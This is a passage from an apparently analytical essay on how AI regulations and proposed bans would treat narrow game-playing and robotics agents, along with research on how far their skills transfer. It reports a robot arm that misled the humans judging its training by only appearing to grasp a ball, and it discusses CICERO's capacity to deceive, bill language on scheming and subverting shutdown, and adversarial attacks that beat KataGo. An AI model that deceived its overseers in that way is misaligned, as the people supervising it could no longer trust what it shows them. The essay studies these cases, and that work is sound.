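AlphaZero's Go network may have passed the monitoring threshold of 10²² operations, though it was far below the ban. Its training used at most 6 × 10²² operations, and it passed the threshold if the chips averaged more than about 18% of their top speed. Nearly all of this computation generated practice games rather than adjusting the network's weights, so the result depends on whether inspectors count both. They would have good reason to, because in RL the practice games are the training data. Inspectors might then have to monitor a Go program but not a small language model trained with less computation.

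A game-playing language model built on something the size of GPT-4 would be over the ban by a factor of about 20, with or without the game. A small one could be legal. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation of a language model at

6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

where tokens are the word fragments it reads. CICERO's language model had 2.7 billion weights, so it would have had to read about 62 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Large language models of its time read one or two trillion at most. CICERO therefore stays clear of the ban, even though it negotiates with people in ordinary language.

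The research exemption is harder to apply than the limits. A team that adjusts rewards and terrain until a robot dog climbs stairs is doing robotics for a specific task. A team that improves PPO, the algorithm that trained the robot dog, may experiment on the same robot, but its results would also apply to language models. Hafner and colleagues designed DreamerV3 to work across many tasks. The exemption would protect the first team but probably not the other two. It is also unclear how the exemption would treat games, because a Go program is an application in that it does one job, but the job has little practical use. No government has adopted the draft.

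### The European Union's test for general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the market, including writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk, which the company must assess and reduce.

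To make the definition easier to apply, the European Commission issued guidelines in July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- its training used more than 10²³ FLOP;
- it can generate language, or images or video from text.

A model that meets both conditions is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. A speech-transcription model, for instance, produces text but can do little else. The guidelines also give the example of a model trained specifically to play chess or video games, which is not general-purpose even if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP.

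The Go network is outside the rules for general-purpose models for three separate reasons: its training stayed below the threshold, it produces no language or pictures, and it closely resembles one of the examples. The walking controller's training also stayed below the threshold, and it produces no language or pictures either. Other parts of EU law, such as product safety rules, may still apply to the machine it runs on.

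A general language model that a developer later trains to play video games does not fit the example, because it was not trained "specifically" for that purpose. Most of its training had nothing to do with games, and it can still write essays, so it remains a general-purpose model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A studio that trains a licensed language model to play characters in its game would rarely come close to that threshold.

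Two features of this law would cause problems if a tool-only regime copied them. A vision-language-action model can begin as a language model but be trained to produce only motor commands. It would then no longer meet the condition about language and images, although its weights may still contain much of the general model's knowledge. The law's duties also apply to models that reach the market. The Act exempts models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, so a company could train a general agent in games for its own research without taking on those duties. That is reasonable for a law about products, but a regime that restricts building general agents would need to cover training.

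### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in the US Congress (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the training of advanced systems, and ban systems that show any of several warning signs.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes two definitions of superintelligence: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks and systems that a developer could easily modify to do so.

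The Go network exceeds human performance in only one domain, so it is not superintelligent under either the "most domains" or the "broad range of tasks" wording. Neither is the walking controller. A network that plays many games is harder to classify under the "tasks" wording. Gato already beat the average human at some Atari games, and a successor might do so at all 57. A prosecutor could count those as 57 tasks, while the developer would count them as one narrow kind of task. Such a network would be less likely to meet the "most domains" test.

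The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan, who cites the sponsors' section-by-section summary. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter. The Go network used less than a hundredth of that much computation. A language model on the scale of GPT-4 is above the threshold, so work on it would have to stop, including any training in games. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes no exemption for particular environments, but reports Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI.

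The bill's ban on warning signs of superintelligence is the part most likely to catch narrow agents. According to the magazine Reason, the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reports that the list also includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, also lists subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability.

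Reason objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors' own press release supports this, since it said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, which closely matches the first trait. The objection is strong for general models. The difficulty for narrow agents is that the ban, as Reason describes it, depends on a single trait and not on size or generality.

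It can be hard to decide whether a walking robot has the capacity to modify its own functions. ANYmal's controller stayed fixed once it was on the robot, so it does not modify its own functions. In *A Walk in the Park*, the robot's policy changed while the robot walked. A training program written by people made the changes, but they depended on what the robot did, and the program could run on a computer the robot carries. If this counts as a system that modifies its own functions, then nearly any robot that learns while operating counts too.

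A narrow system can also accelerate AI research. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a single-player game and trained AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, to play it. AlphaTensor's gains were too modest to "greatly accelerate" the field, but a stronger successor could do so and still be unable to do anything except play that game.

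The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Reason reports that Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would not cover Go programs or walking robots but might cover a successor to AlphaTensor. Lawmakers in the United Kingdom also have a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

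### Does a program that bluffs have the capacity to deceive humans?

Good poker requires bluffing. Suppose the pot holds P chips and one player, who has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, bets B more. The opponent can fold or pay B to see the cards. Calling wins P + B if the bet was a bluff and loses B if it was not. When a fraction b of the bets are bluffs, calling breaks even if

b(P + B) = (1 − b)B, which gives b = B / (P + 2B)

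When a player bets the size of the pot, one in three of those bets should be a bluff. If the player bluffs less often, the opponent has good reason to fold every time. Bluffing more often loses money to an opponent who always calls.

A program can learn to bluff without anyone teaching it to. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, learned its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself. That strategy is a set of probabilities for each situation, including some probability of betting heavily on a weak hand. Pluribus does not use language, and it does not need a model of what its opponent believes.

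Whether this is deception depends on the definition. If a system deceives people whenever it gains by leading them to false conclusions, Pluribus does so routinely, since an opponent who folds the better hand has usually drawn a false conclusion about the cards. If deception requires an intention to create a false belief, a table of probabilities probably doesn't qualify. A statute that refers to a "capacity" favours the first definition, because an inspector can test for a capacity without settling what the program intends, for example by watching Pluribus repeatedly mislead its opponents.

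A defender of the program could argue that poker players agree to be bluffed. In Suits's terms, they accept the rules for the sake of the game, and the rules allow misleading bets. This is a good moral defence, but it would work legally only if the law had a clause about consent, since someone who agreed to be deceived has still been deceived.

CICERO is harder to defend. Because it recalculates its plan after every message, it can promise support to one player, receive an offer from another and then attack the player it promised to help. The promise matches the plan when CICERO makes it, so by a strict definition it is not a lie. But CICERO has the capacity to deceive, because if an engineer gave its language model false planned moves, the model would write persuasive messages about moves that CICERO did not intend to make. Diplomacy players consent to betrayal, but the people in the online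 league had not agreed to play against a machine.

On a plain reading of "deceive humans", both programs have the trait, CICERO more clearly. A court could still exclude them based on the phrase "could lead to". If a listed trait counts only where it could lead to superintelligence, the makers of Pluribus can argue that bluffing at cards could not. That argument fails if the six traits count automatically because Congress listed them. This uncertainty matters to developers because the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

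Other laws and bills use narrower wording. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", according to the text on congress.wiki. A game opponent is normally neither a designer nor an operator, so Pluribus and CICERO would normally fall outside the definition. An exception might arise when designers test their program by playing against it, as many do.

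The narrower definition could still apply to some narrow agents. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to grasp a ball, using people's judgments of short video clips as the reward. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. It had even less understanding of other minds than a poker program, but it misled the people overseeing its training, whom S. 2938 aims to protect. The word "to" in "to deceive" may imply a purpose, which would exclude the arm but also make it hard to prove that any system trained by RL meets the definition.

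The EU's AI Act takes a third approach, based on harm. It bans purposefully deceptive techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A lost game of Diplomacy does not meet that standard, but a poker program that secretly took people's savings on a gambling site might meet it.

The wording about deceiving designers and operators fits a tool-only regime best, because a system that misleads its own overseers is harder to control. It doesn't cover agents that only deceive opponents in a game, so games need no special exemption. Its weakness is that it also wouldn't cover a general model that defrauds the public on its owner's instructions, so fraud would need a separate rule.

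### Which sense of "narrow" each text relies on

Proposals and laws differ on whether an agent counts as narrow because of its task, interface, origin or measured competence, and they often leave the criterion implicit.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Go network | Walking controller | Game-playing language model | Sense of "narrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's scheme | proposal | acceptable | acceptable | restricted once autonomous and highly capable | competence, partly task |
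| Future of Life Institute's tiers | proposal | tier 1 or 2 | tier 1 or 2 | tier 3 if as capable as o3; banned above 10²⁷ FLOP | competence |
| Scientist AI | research programme | an agent with very few possible actions | an agent with few possible actions | close to what Bengio and colleagues warn against | none directly; interface affects the degree of agency |
| MIRI's draft agreement | draft | allowed, perhaps monitored | allowed | banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | task, for research only |
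| EU guidelines | in use; the Act's duties apply | not general-purpose | not general-purpose | general-purpose if the original model was | interface, then competence |
| S. 5493 | introduced, not passed | probably allowed | allowed, unless learning on the job counts | paused from 10²⁵ operations; banned if it shows a listed trait | competence for superintelligence; none for the listed traits |

Competence is the most common criterion in these proposals and laws. This creates a problem for the Future of Life Institute's tiers, which require some developers to register or seek approval before anyone can measure a system's competence. The EU guidelines reduce the problem by considering computation and type of output first, which a company knows in advance, and using competence only for exceptions.

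Proposals and laws rely least on a system's origin, although origin most clearly separates the walking controller from the language model. The EU guidelines come close to using it in their rule on modified models, but that rule decides which company has the duties, not whether the model is general. A limit on total computation is a rough substitute for origin, because the total for a system built on a large general model includes that model's pretraining. But it misses small general models such as CICERO's, and it can subject a Go program to monitoring.

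S. 5493 leaves the status of narrow agents most open. A narrow agent could in principle have any one of five kinds of ability that the bill's sponsors and the press have described, and be unable to do anything else. How the bill classifies such an agent would depend on how a court read "could lead to", which raises the factual question of whether a skill learned in one game, such as bluffing, can become part of something more general.

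## Whether agents trained from scratch carry skills out of their domain

The case for exempting games and simulators assumes that skills learned there don't transfer to other domains. There are reasons to expect this of agents trained from scratch. A narrow interface, like that of AlphaZero's chess network, rules out tasks in any other format. In addition, a trick that works only in the training environment gets as much reward as an understanding that would also work elsewhere. If a level always has a wall in the same place, a policy can memorise when to jump and never learn to recognise walls. A network that starts from random weights also has no earlier knowledge to draw on, whereas a person who picks up a new platform game already knows to avoid spikes.

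Researchers need experiments to find out how far a skill carries over to a new task with the same format. They have tested agents on new levels of a familiar game, against unusual opponents, and on new games with the same controls.

### How many levels it takes to learn a game

In 2018 most RL researchers tested agents on the same levels used for training, so a high score could reflect either skill or memory. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to separate the two. The player starts at the left end of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the right end. Touching any obstacle on the way is fatal. A program generates a practically endless supply of levels.

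The team used PPO to train agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. One more agent got a new level every time, about two million in all. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, then played unseen levels with its weights frozen. The team ran the experiment with two image-processing networks, an older one with three layers and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Deeper network: training levels solved | Deeper network: new levels solved | Older network: new levels solved |
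|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 87.6% |
| unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 90.0% |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new levels that had the same rules and came from the same generator. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels before it did nearly as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. Mazes required more training levels. Agents trained on 1,000 random mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and a small gap remained even at 64,000 mazes.

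Cobbe and colleagues also tried to reduce memorisation without adding levels. Several standard methods from image recognition helped, but making some of the agent's actions random helped more, presumably because a memorised sequence of moves fails when a random action interrupts it.

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a separate agent for each game. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on old ones, and larger networks did better on new levels.

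Cobbe and colleagues also trained some agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as Atari agents train. The agent always began at the first level and moved to the next each time it completed one. In most games it got through several levels and seemed to be learning to play. When the levels came in random order, scores fell sharply, and the team concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the game's levels in general.

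Agents that train on one fixed game still struggle to carry their skills even to altered versions of that game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on modified Atari games, some of them simpler than the originals. People cope well with the simpler versions, but the agents' scores dropped sharply with each of the several training algorithms tested. The agents had relied on shortcuts, which are features of the original game that happened to correlate with success.

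If training on 100 levels of a game prepares an agent poorly for a new level, it is unlikely to prepare the agent for office work. However, training on more levels can broaden a skill. In CoinRun, agents that trained on enough levels handled new ones almost perfectly.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by self-play, like AlphaZero, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. This adversary started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and could use that copy's network to predict its replies.

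The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead little or not at all. After the team blocked that strategy, a second adversary learned a better one: it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones.

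An adversary using the ring attack won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of its games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary was not good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it.

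A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other players have since used it against several other strong Go programs.

An amateur can learn to see when a large ring of stones is in danger. KataGo learned to judge whether stones are safe in a way that works in the positions self-play tends to produce but fails on these rings, evidently because self-play produces them too rarely. The attack shows that a program can become superhuman without learning a basic principle of its game in a form that covers unfamiliar cases. It was designed to find the worst case, so it isn't evidence that KataGo is weak in ordinary games.

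KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of practice games from ring positions. The new versions beat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against one of them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested that defence and two others more thoroughly:

- The developer continued to add ring positions to KataGo's training. Against the version of May 2024, a retrained adversary won 56% of games, even with KataGo using 65,536 search steps per move.
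- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo learned to resist it. The final version usually beat the earlier adversaries. A newly trained one, with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation, beat it in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096.
- They trained a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the old kind was the cause. It lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

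The defences made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter the trap. There are similar signs in smaller games. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removed some of the legal actions of self-play agents in simplified poker and other games. The agents did badly in all seven environments, and further training did not help them recover. This is weaker evidence than the Go attack, because taking away a player's options changes the game.

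KataGo's weakness suggests that even a very strong narrow agent has little knowledge it could use in other domains. Such agents can also fail without warning in unfamiliar situations, so a regulator should not conclude that they are safe within their own domains.

### Training on a vast range of tasks

DeepMind's XLand project took a different approach. Instead of making an agent very good at one game, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built a system that generates new games. Each takes place in a three-dimensional world with ramps, raised floors, a few coloured objects and up to three players. A task consists of a world, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding an object or seeing an opponent, for example

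(φ₁ and φ₂) or (φ₂ and φ₃ and φ₄)

where each φ is a relation that is true or false at a given moment. The agent earns 1 for every time step in which all the relations in at least one bracket are true. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is "see the opponent", and the hider's goal is the opposite.

The agent receives a first-person image and an encoded goal, but not its reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded. It trained on about 700,000 different games. A filter selected tasks in which the agent could beat a player making random moves but did not yet score highly. Removing this filter cut performance by about 65% in one experiment.

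The final agent scored on every unseen test task that a person could solve, though the bar was low, since a single rewarded time step counted as scoring. It also played capture the flag and hide and seek, which the team had kept out of training. In another test, the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp, which never happened in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may simply have learned to throw things around when nothing else works.

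The agent also failed in ways that reflect its training. No training world had a pit without an exit, and when a test world had one, the agent fell in and got stuck. It could not build several ramps in a row, and when another player was following it, it did not work out how to lead that player to a particular spot.

Thirty minutes of further training on each new task raised the agent's average score from 39% to 77% of the maximum possible in an episode, which was 900. An agent that started from random weights and got the same 30 minutes reached 9%, and on most tasks it never scored. Broad training in a game can therefore produce an agent that developers can adapt with little further training to new tasks in the same kind of world.

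AdA, XLand's successor, learns a new task without further changes to its weights. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules that the player may have to discover. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a new object appear. AdA gets several tries at the same task. The world resets after each one, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can use what it found out earlier.

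Meta-RL trains an agent over many tasks, with repeated tries at each. Because the tasks keep changing, a fixed solution earns little reward, so training reinforces a way of finding solutions, such as trying combinations of objects, remembering the results and repeating what worked. RL changes the weights slowly over billions of steps, but the resulting policy can learn within minutes.

AdA had 353 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as the ANYmal walking controller, and trained for 100 billion time steps. Its training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. A try lasts at least 75 time steps, so AdA can have had at most

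100 billion ÷ 75 ≈ 1.3 billion

tries, which would cover about 5% of the pool even if no task had ever repeated. Memorising solutions was not a workable strategy.

AdA improved with extra tries on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved over successive tries about as quickly as human players did. The comparison of final scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to move another, which is rarely needed in XLand.

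### Many worlds and many robot bodies

In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025), researchers trained a policy by RL on many tasks in Minecraft, then ran it in two other families of virtual worlds and on a physical wheeled robot. This was possible because all these settings provide camera images and accept similar movement commands. RL in Minecraft raised the robot's success at finding a ball by up to 41%, although the robot sometimes hit obstacles and often failed when the target was further away.

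This policy did not learn entirely from scratch, because the part that processes images had already trained on a wide range of pictures. The researchers credit this part for the policy's limited ability in new worlds before RL. The result shows that RL in a game can improve a skill used outside the game, but it doesn't show that a network starting from random weights would have improved in the same way.

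A single policy can also control different robot bodies. The method that taught ANYmal to walk needed a new training run for each robot. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a policy trained on about 1,000 different bodies, which then controlled two physical robots, one four-legged and one humanoid, without further training. Like Gato, the policy learned by imitation, in this case from two billion steps of expert demonstrations.

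*OmniAct* (2026) goes further, with a single policy meant for a million robot bodies. The policy succeeded in 63% of 2,000 test episodes with unfamiliar simulated robots. On the kinds of task that OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra also attempted, the policy succeeded 65% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 41%. GPT-6 Astra kept trying new solutions but was still behind when it had twice as many steps. Training on many bodies seems to have been better preparation for new ones than GPT-6 Astra's broad knowledge.

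### Why some skills reach further

The best evidence that breadth is a cause comes from CoinRun. When agents trained on more levels, with the same game, network, algorithm and amount of practice, their success on new levels rose from 67% to 98%. Similarly, AdA agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on unseen tasks than those trained on a pool of 200 million, and larger networks gained more from the larger pool.

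Breadth here means how varied the training of a single set of weights is. DreamerV3 was tested on more than 150 tasks, but a separate agent was trained for each one, so that range is not evidence of breadth.

Memory determines whether an agent can get better at a new task while doing it. AdA did not adapt when built with a standard recurrent network, which compresses all its past inputs into one running summary. Adding attention, which lets the network draw on information from particular earlier moments, recovered most of the full system's performance. Longer memories also helped. A walking controller that receives only current measurements and its own last action has no comparable way to learn from earlier attempts.

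Larger networks also helped in both Procgen and AdA, but they did not remove the need for varied tasks. AdA's results suggest that large networks are especially prone to overfitting when the pool of tasks is small.

Every XLand task has the same controls and first-person view, and similar physics. AdA could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in XLand, but it had no way to read an email or operate a spreadsheet. In the terms used earlier, its origin and interface were narrow, while its tasks and its competence within XLand were broad.

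How widely the skills of an agent trained from scratch transfer therefore depends on how varied its training is, within the limits of its interface, and not on whether the environment is a game. CoinRun with 100 levels and XLand with billions of tasks are both games, so an exemption for games would treat them alike. The evidence supports the exemption's premise for agents that train on one game or one robot, but not for every agent trained from scratch. It also leaves open what would happen if someone applied AdA's kind of training to a much wider environment, such as a simulated computer with real software on it.

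At least one well-funded company is betting that RL can produce general systems. Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, is valued at $5 billion. It wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Adshead (2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*) calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it does not rely on large language models, and its planned systems "superlearners". If it trains them from random weights and succeeds, an exemption for systems trained that way would cover the kind of system a tool-only regime is meant to restrict.

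## Whether language models trained on games improve at other tasks

An agent trained from scratch can use its skills only on tasks its interface lets it reach. A general language model reads and writes text, so a developer can train it on poker and then ask it a mathematics question. If game training makes such a model better at unrelated work, an exemption for games would let developers improve general agents outside the regime's rules.

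### How a game can change a general model

A language model playing a game reads a description of the position, writes out some reasoning and ends with a move. The game software uses only the move, but training makes the whole passage, including the reasoning, a little more likely after a win and a little less likely after a loss. Over thousands of games, the effects of luck average out, and the kinds of reasoning that tend to come before good moves become more common.

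Training a language model on a game could improve its work on other tasks by strengthening habits of reasoning that those tasks also use. In Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Suppose the model holds the jack and its opponent bets another chip. The model might write that there are two cases, folding, which loses one chip, and calling, which loses two because a jack can't win, and then fold. Rewarding this passage strengthens the choice to fold a jack, and it may also strengthen the habit of listing cases and comparing them. The same weights produce the model's answers to mathematics problems, where listing cases is often useful. A poker program trained from scratch could learn to fold the jack just as reliably, but it writes no sentences, so it has no such habit to strengthen.

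Training might instead strengthen a rule of thumb about jacks that is useless elsewhere, or a bad habit such as exploiting flaws in the scoring. The training algorithm rewards a win the same way in each case.

### Self-play in three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. Training took 400 updates of 128 samples each on eight graphics processors.

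Self-play with one set of weights has a complication, because whenever one side wins the other loses. Liu and colleagues therefore judged each result against what that side usually achieves:

A = R − b

The training scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then subtracts a running average of past results for the same game and the same side. If the difference is positive, the model becomes more likely to write the passages it wrote as that player, and if it is negative, less likely. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so if that side averages 0.4, a win counts as only 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without these separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its passages shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, so game training can also make a general model worse.

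The team tested the trained models on eight benchmarks (standard test sets), six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives the average score in per cent. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights, and "Base" marks a model trained on broad data but not yet trained to follow instructions.

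| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two, which had already had further training, gained 2.0 and 1.4.

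The improvement in reasoning depended on self-play as well as on the games. When the 4B model trained against a fixed opponent, a small version of Google's Gemini, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues think the model had learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

They also had another language model, GPT-4.1, label the reasoning in 290 games and about 47,000 mathematics solutions to look for habits that might explain the gains. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values, which is central to poker, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. This fits the idea that general habits carry over more easily than specialised ones, though it doesn't prove that the habits caused the higher scores.

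Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to select for general habits directly. They kept the three games and Qwen3-4B-Base but changed the training signal to

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

where A is the same quantity as before. GPT-4 reads a sample of the games and supplies the other two numbers. φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is, so a win based on "king beats queen" counts for much less than one based on comparing expected values. ψ runs from −1 to 1 and rewards reasoning that develops from turn to turn.

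The score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose by about 10 points to 77.9%. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the score doubled from 10% to 20%, a difference of only three problems out of 30. Feng and colleagues also repeated the SPIRAL training using its published code. On problems from another competition, the 2023 AMC, their model's score fell from 50% before the training to 45% after it. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same competition. The size of these gains evidently varies a lot between set-ups.

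Stratagem's training took about 30 hours of GPU time and $100 in GPT-4 fees. It would count as training in games under an exemption defined by domain, even though part of the reward was for reasoning that GPT-4 rated as useful outside games.

### Snake, rotated objects and mathematics

The models in *SPIRAL* saw only text. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also reads images, on two games. In a two-player version of Snake, the model looked at the board and named the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it looked at two views of an object and had to tell whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The team generated 36,000 examples for each game.

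The model's average on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. MM-Eureka, a version of the same model that another team had trained on mathematics, scored 50.1%. On one of two geometry tests, MM-Eureka was slightly ahead, at 53.1% to 51.0%. On the other it scored 3.8%, while the untrained model gets 45.6%. A drop that steep probably means the scoring software couldn't read MM-Eureka's answers. Xie and colleagues include that score in the geometry averages they report, which put the game-trained model ahead by 57.1% to 28.4%.

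This study is more informative than most because it included two controls. In one, the model trained on Snake with random moves marked as correct. Its average across mathematics, geometry and questions about scenes of simple objects stayed at about 49%, while correct labels raised it to 62%, so the improvement required learning to play well, not just practice at formatting answers. In the other, the model learned the same Snake data by supervised training, in which it copies the right answers, and its mathematics average fell to 38.0%.

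A third comparison weakens the claim about mathematics. The game instructions included advice written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by adding up horizontal and vertical distances. With this advice, training on Snake alone raised the mathematics average from 47.7% to 49.4%. Without it, the average reached only 48.0%, so most of the small gain depended on mathematical instructions.

The trained model also did better at some Atari games it had never practised. Its score doubled in *Ms. Pac-Man* and more than tripled in *Space Invaders*, but fell from 9 to 0 in *Breakout* and stayed the same in *Pong*. Xie and colleagues report that the total score across seven games nearly doubled, but *Ms. Pac-Man* accounts for about 70% of the increase.

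### How far ordinary reasoning training carries over

Developers already use RL to train language models on mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Games would be a special concern only if training on them had an effect that training on mathematics and programming does not.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, rewarding correct final answers. The model's scores also rose on tests outside mathematics, from 29.7% to 40.6% in programming, from 42.6% to 57.7% in graduate-level science and from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench, a test of planning.

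Copies that learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions also improved at planning and science, but they got worse at programming and at most tasks that need little reasoning. Their score for following instructions fell from 69% to about 42%, while the RL version stayed at 70%. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 published models. They also found that RL changed the model's internal representations and word choice much less than imitation did, which may explain the contrast. A model trained by RL learns from passages it wrote itself, so the training is less likely to move it away from what it already does well.

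*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 18 published models before and after RL training. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 points in others, but results varied widely. One programming model gained 30 points at programming and lost 23 in other subjects, while a larger model trained by the same method gained about 24 points in both.

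Hu and colleagues then trained a 1.5B model themselves on 40,000 problems from one subject at a time. Training on mathematics helped with programming but not with medical, legal or financial questions, and the gap between trained and untrained subjects widened as training went on. They attribute this to the structure of the tasks, since mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing ambiguous passages in a long document.

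Different starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues started from a base model. It scored 10.7% on ACPBench before RL, which is worse than guessing because the questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so RL must have partly taught it to give usable answers. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues used a 1.5B model that had already learned to reason step by step from a stronger model's solutions. The SPIRAL results also show large gains for base models and small ones for models that had already had further training.

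### Games compared with mathematics and code

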